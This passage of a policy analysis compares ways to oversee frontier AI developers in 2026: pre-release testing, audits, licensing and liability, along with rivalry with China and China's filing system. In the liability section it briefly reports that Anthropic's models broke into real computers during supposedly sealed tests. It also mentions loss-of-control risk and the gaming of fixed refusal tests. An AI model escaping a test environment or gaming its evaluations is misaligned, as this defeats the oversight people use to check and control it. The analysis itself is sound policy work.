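The clearest case of AI work moving because of a rule is Chinese companies renting chips in third countries after the United States stopped them from buying the best ones. They moved their computing abroad and kept their staff at home. But American chip controls denied them something essential, while a duty to test a model or report an accident only makes the model more expensive to develop. Scherer's prediction still fits small teams that fine-tune open-weight models, since they can work from anywhere.

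### Rivalry with China

The argument about China is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on developers relocating. If American rules slow American developers and China's developers carry on, China may take the lead. The Trump administration has emphasised outpacing China, and Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the race model, this is a belief in high enmity between two teams, which makes both take more risks.

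The strength of the argument from rivalry with China depends on the size of the American lead and the length of the delay. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China kept progressing at the same rate, a complete six-week halt in American development would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A 30-day test before release would cause much less delay, because the developer can keep working on its next model while officials examine the finished one. Rules on reporting accidents or admitting inspectors would cause almost none. Rivalry with China is therefore a serious objection to a long American pause, but a weak objection to most of the regulation that governments have passed.

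The lead also depends partly on policy, since chip controls and action against distillation hold Chinese developers back. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

None of this would slow development for as long as some people think necessary. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would require slowing development for many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States cannot do it without an international agreement. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and would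 seek coordination with China while keeping the export controls.

The dispute depends on whether each government would believe the other. Outside evaluators could confirm to developers that a rival has slowed down, but neither the United States nor China has agreed to let the other's inspectors into its companies. The United States took a small step in September, when the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

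## Proposals for overseeing developers: testing, audits, licences and liability

Because AI companies find it hard to slow down together and risky to do so alone, outside checks on their work are important. Governments, companies and scholars have proposed four main forms of oversight: officials can test a model before release, auditors can examine the company, regulators can block a release, and courts can make the developer pay for harm. American developers have voluntarily accepted some testing and auditing, but federal licensing of frontier models has only been proposed.

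### Testing before release

The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 invites developers to show the government their strongest models early. If a model counts as a "covered frontier model" under the NSA's secret cyber benchmarks, its developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. According to the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of models.

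The 30 days were a compromise. A draft from May allowed up to 90, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House postponed the signing, planned for 21 May, over worries about American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

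Developers face no penalty for staying out, but *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns that those that do may find it harder to win government contracts or get early help from federal cybersecurity programmes. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the arrangement "soft compliance". She thinks a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. OpenAI's experience in June supports her view, since officials approved the first customers for GPT-5.6 one by one.

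The order left the details to a framework, due by 1 August. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. On 4 August officials discussed it privately with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. According to 高, the participants were still considering whether they needed another meeting, and the White House had not put one department or official in charge. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September.

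A bill in the Senate would have given a new AI Safety Board 45 days' access to models. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it on 29 September.

Fifteen more days would help the testers, but officials' power to act on the results matters more. Under the June order, a developer can release its model on day 31 whatever the testers have found. The Commerce Department had to use export controls to stop Claude Fable 5. Officials had helped test that model's safeguards before its launch, so a government also needs a way to respond to flaws found after release.

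Testing gives officials direct evidence about a model, which is better than a company's summary, but it reveals much less about the company. The order's 30-day period does not address internal use, and the scheme depends on developers to come forward.

### Outside audits

Auditors examine the company as well as its models. They can read internal records, check whether staff follow the company's safety framework, and inspect models the company never releases. Audits can also continue through the year, so they depend less on release dates.

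On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation, with only a vague reference to future laws. The companies promised stronger internal controls and agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

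The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

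The companies will hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors would presumably check. They have set no date for completing an audit.

The accord also leaves the auditors' independence largely undefined, so a company may be able to choose, pay and replace its own. The scope of the audits is just as unclear, since checking that a system works as intended could mean a short test of one product or a year inside the company. A model can also work as intended and still help a criminal. The published commitments include no penalty for failing an audit or missing a deadline. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police safety, but named no members.

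The experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked matters a great deal. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. For about half of the factories in the sample, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors became much more truthful, and the factories reduced their pollution.

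A government could similarly charge developers a fee and use it to pay auditors it had assigned. This would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations can audit a frontier developer, and because repeating METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic is much harder than repeating a measurement of smoke. Google has proposed an independent body, with industry support and federal supervision, to verify voluntary audits, according to 高. That would make it harder for a company to pick a lenient auditor, but the body might still depend on the industry for money.

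An auditor with full access can learn more than a government tester who sees only a finished model. But the auditor cannot stop a release, and under the accord it would examine only companies that volunteered.

### Licences and powers to block a release

If a developer needs a licence to release a model, a slow regulator delays the release instead of acting too late. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early case for considering licensing. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards and compulsory registration and reporting. To enforce the standards, a regulator could penalise violations or, more strictly, require a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps to train one.

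Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that licensing could slow innovation and help established companies, and did not treat it as the only option. Some of them, including Jade Leung of OpenAI, worked for AI developers at the time.

A licence to train would protect against theft of a model's weights and dangerous use inside the company, which a licence to release comes too late to prevent. But the regulator would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. It could reasonably check the company's security and testing plans, but not what the model would be able to do.

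American proposals mostly concern release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 for a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI systems. Under the original bill, the Department of Energy would run the programme, and a company would pay at least $1 million a day if it deployed a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part. Developers would have to cooperate with the evaluation but would not have to pass it, so the bill falls short of full licensing.

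The minimum fine is too small to worry the largest companies. Anthropic's annual revenue was running at about $65 billion in August, or $178 million a day, so $1 million is less than 0.6 per cent of one day's revenue. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections.

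Senators Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the majority leader, were negotiating a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters' account of the unpublished draft. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests.

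By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee action would have to wait for the session between the election and the new Congress, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In the House, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte were promoting a broader bill, the Frontier Act. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had a bill that would require a "kill switch" that a person could activate.

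#### Anthropic's two versions

In June, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified outsider would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or an authorised private organisation, as in a regulatory market. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

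The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would give the government less power. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

Under the Senate draft, the government blocks the model, which stays off the market unless the company sues and wins. Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge first. "Imminent" is also a hard standard to meet for a model nobody outside the company has used. Officials might have good evidence that a model could help someone make a virus, but no evidence that anyone was about to try. The court test protects companies against a hasty or malicious order, but a legislature could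 get much of that protection by letting officials block a release for a few weeks and requiring a judge's approval to extend the block.

Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company had previously opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong, and after the leak it said it would rewrite the wording. OpenAI wants federal rules to replace state ones. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, suggested first getting several states to pass similar laws, then asking Congress to adopt the result nationally, according to 高.

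#### How far aircraft are a guide

Aviation grew under strict licensing and became very safe. But an aircraft design stays much the same for years after the FAA certifies it, whereas AI developers update their models every few months. An AI regulator would have to decide which changes require a new test. It would also have to rely on the companies' knowledge, as the FAA does when it lets manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional investigation found that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and had not supervised it properly. Governments have even fewer people who can check a frontier model than an aircraft design.

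Licensing gives regulators the most power of the four kinds of oversight to intervene in time. It also gives developers a strong reason to hand over information, because they can't get a licence without doing so. The regulator still needs a threshold for deciding which models need a licence, and compute thresholds become outdated quickly. Regulators can also reverse a release only if the model is closed.

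### China's filing system

China already requires something much like a licence for many AI services offered to the public. Since August 2023, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* have applied to services that generate text, images and other content for people in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The authorities call this filing, but a company cannot lawfully launch such a service without completing it.

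The provider prepares the evidence. A technical standard from February 2024 requires it to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and reject the data if fewer than 96 per cent are acceptable. It must also write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 500 others that the model should refuse to answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of those 500 or more. The provider uses another set to check that the model does not refuse too many harmless questions. It submits its report to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews it before the national regulator does.

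By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. A company that builds a product on a model with a completed filing can usually use a simpler local registration. This helps regulators handle long supply chains, because they know which model each registered product uses and do not have to reassess the model for each one.

China's system shows that a government can process hundreds of services without stopping a fast-moving industry. Chinese companies developed most of the leading open-weight models while it was in force. The system is much weaker evidence that licensing can prevent a catastrophe. Most of the listed risks concern illegal or politically unwelcome content, discrimination, privacy and commercial rights, which examiners can check by reading a model's answers. Finding out whether an agent can break into a company's network takes far more work. The measures also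 exempt research and internal use that don't serve the public, so a developer could keep a dangerous model in-house for months without filing.

A developer can also pass a test that uses a fixed list of questions by training its model to refuse them, without changing what the model knows. Anyone who downloads the weights can then undo the refusals.

### Liability

A legislature can also let developers release what they like and make them pay for any damage their systems cause. In 2016, Scherer proposed combining this liability with voluntary certification. A new agency would certify AI systems as safe, using test results that developers submitted. It could not ban uncertified systems, because Scherer feared that bans would stifle innovation.

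If a certified system hurt someone, the victim would have to prove in court that a company had been negligent, meaning it had failed to take reasonable care. The makers and sellers of an uncertified system would face strict liability, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful. Their liability would also be "joint and several", so the victim could collect the full amount from any company that helped develop, sell or operate the system. That company could then try to recover part of the money from the others.

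Suppose an uncertified AI medical assistant causes $10 million of harm, and a court finds the startup that designed it 80 per cent responsible and the hospital supplier that sold it 20 per cent. If the startup is bankrupt, the supplier pays the whole $10 million. Knowing this, large companies would probably refuse to sell products with uncertified parts. They would in effect enforce certification on small developers the agency might never find.

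Scherer also proposed a public fund for people hurt by certified systems whose makers could not pay. When a victim won a negligence case over the design of a certified system, the agency would publish a report like those that follow plane crashes. Tests in secure environments before certification would be exempt from strict liability. This exemption would need careful wording today, because Anthropic's models broke into real computers during tests that the company believed it had sealed off from the internet.

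Liability does not require a compute threshold, since it applies to whatever causes the harm. Courts can also make companies produce internal documents, which may reveal more than a voluntary audit. But Scherer pointed out that judges can do little until somebody has suffered harm and sued. One state's rulings do not bind another's courts, so the rules for a new technology may stay unclear for years. Lawyers also choose cases they expect to be profitable, so they may concentrate on self-driving cars even if another kind of AI is more dangerous.

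The largest disasters are where liability works worst, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Imagine a developer with $50 billion in assets whose model has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

but the most the company can expect to lose is

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year

Liability alone therefore gives the developer a reason to spend up to $50 million on removing the risk, a twentieth of what the precaution is worth to society. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers were willing to cover the risk and able to price it. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and pay into a shared fund after a serious accident, but the law also caps the total they pay. Liability works much better for frequent, limited harms, such as bad medical advice or an AI agent deleting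 a customer's records.

#### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court under California's laws against unfair business practices. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models before a catastrophe occurs. Their evidence includes warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. Two months earlier, subscribers had sued several of the same companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

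If the nonprofits won, the court could intervene earlier than most regulators, since its order would cover models still in development. But a judge with no technical staff would have to decide which models count as the most advanced and what would make it safe to continue, relying largely on experts hired by the two sides. The suit could also discourage executives from being honest about risks, if their statements become grounds for closing down a company's research. Basu reports that Anthropic, for example, warned investors in its draft prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

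### Queues, incumbents and political favour

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, has made the best-known case against a licensing agency, which he calls "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that issue driving licences. He argues that Anthropic wants strict rules that only it can easily follow, and that licensing would hold models up in long queues while China carried on without such delays (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

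In a post on X that Kahn quotes, Amodei had already written that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, for instance by exempting developers below a certain revenue or training cost. Kahn adds that large restaurant chains comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is imperfect because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, but that difference also weakens Sacks's argument. A company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can usually afford to have it tested, so the price of chips keeps out many more competitors than a testing fee would.

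Some of these rules would favour incumbents more than other rules would. Amodei wants developers to have a duty to keep model weights secure, which a developer whose business is publishing them cannot meet. Unless the law treats open-weight models separately, this duty would protect companies like Anthropic from some of their cheapest competitors. The secret American framework also favours the companies that have seen it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Levi and colleagues advise companies to have staff with security clearances ready for the classified tests, which is easier for Google than for a startup.

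Queues depend on how many models need a review and how long each review takes. Kumar and Manning's median forecast has the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP rising from 24 to 47 during 2027, which is 23 new ones. If a regulator spent 30 days on each, it would have on average

23 × 30/365 ≈ 1.9

models under review at once. With 90 days it would have 5.7. Updates to existing models could multiply these numbers, and developers may release several models in the same week. Still, an agency that could examine three or four models at a time would have few long queues under a 30-day limit. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 on a small budget. A government that introduced licensing without hiring anyone would prove Sacks right.

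Chinese companies already have to complete a filing before they launch a public chatbot. The Chinese rules mostly address dangers other than those an American safety test would cover, so they do not guarantee that China would match such a test. But they make it hard to argue that any approval process would give China the lead.

Political misuse is a more serious danger. Officials who can block a model can also punish a company they dislike or help one they favour. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic before it restricted the company's models in June. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. Nobody has shown that the money affected any decision about a model, but if a company lost a licence and OpenAI benefited, that company would wonder whether the donation had played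 a part.

The June events also show that a government without a licensing law can still stop a release. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain the basis for its restrictions on Anthropic, and wanted clear public rules in place of changing ad hoc orders. A statute could limit the government to a few specified risks, require written reasons and allow a quick appeal, which are the kind of safeguards Amodei asks for. They would give a company grounds to go to court, whereas the June order expressly creates no enforceable rights. They would not stop a determined president from applying pressure in private.

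In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish the August framework and develop it openly. The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but it could still publish the kinds of ability it tests for, how serious a result has to be, who decides and how a developer can object.

Foreign and open-weight developers remain the hardest to oversee, since those with no American business can ignore testing requirements, audits and court judgments. This is a good reason to seek similar rules abroad, but a weaker one to leave American closed models unregulated, because they are usually the first to have a new dangerous ability.

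### The four kinds of oversight compared

The ratings for testing and audits assume the voluntary American schemes, while those for licences and liability assume that a legislature passes a law.

| | Finding the developer | Deciding what is covered | Learning what the developer is doing | Intervening in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers come forward | Secret test of cyber abilities | Good on the model, poor on internal use | Only if the developer agrees to wait |
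| Outside audit | Only companies that sign up | The whole company, but scope unclear | Potentially the best, with full access | Weak, since auditors can only report |
| Licence or power to block | Good for large developers, poor for small or foreign ones | Needs a threshold that officials keep up to date | Good, because a licence depends on disclosure | Strong for closed models; before publication only for open ones |
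| Liability | Victims have to trace the developer | Any system that causes harm | Detailed but late, through court documents | Mostly after the harm |
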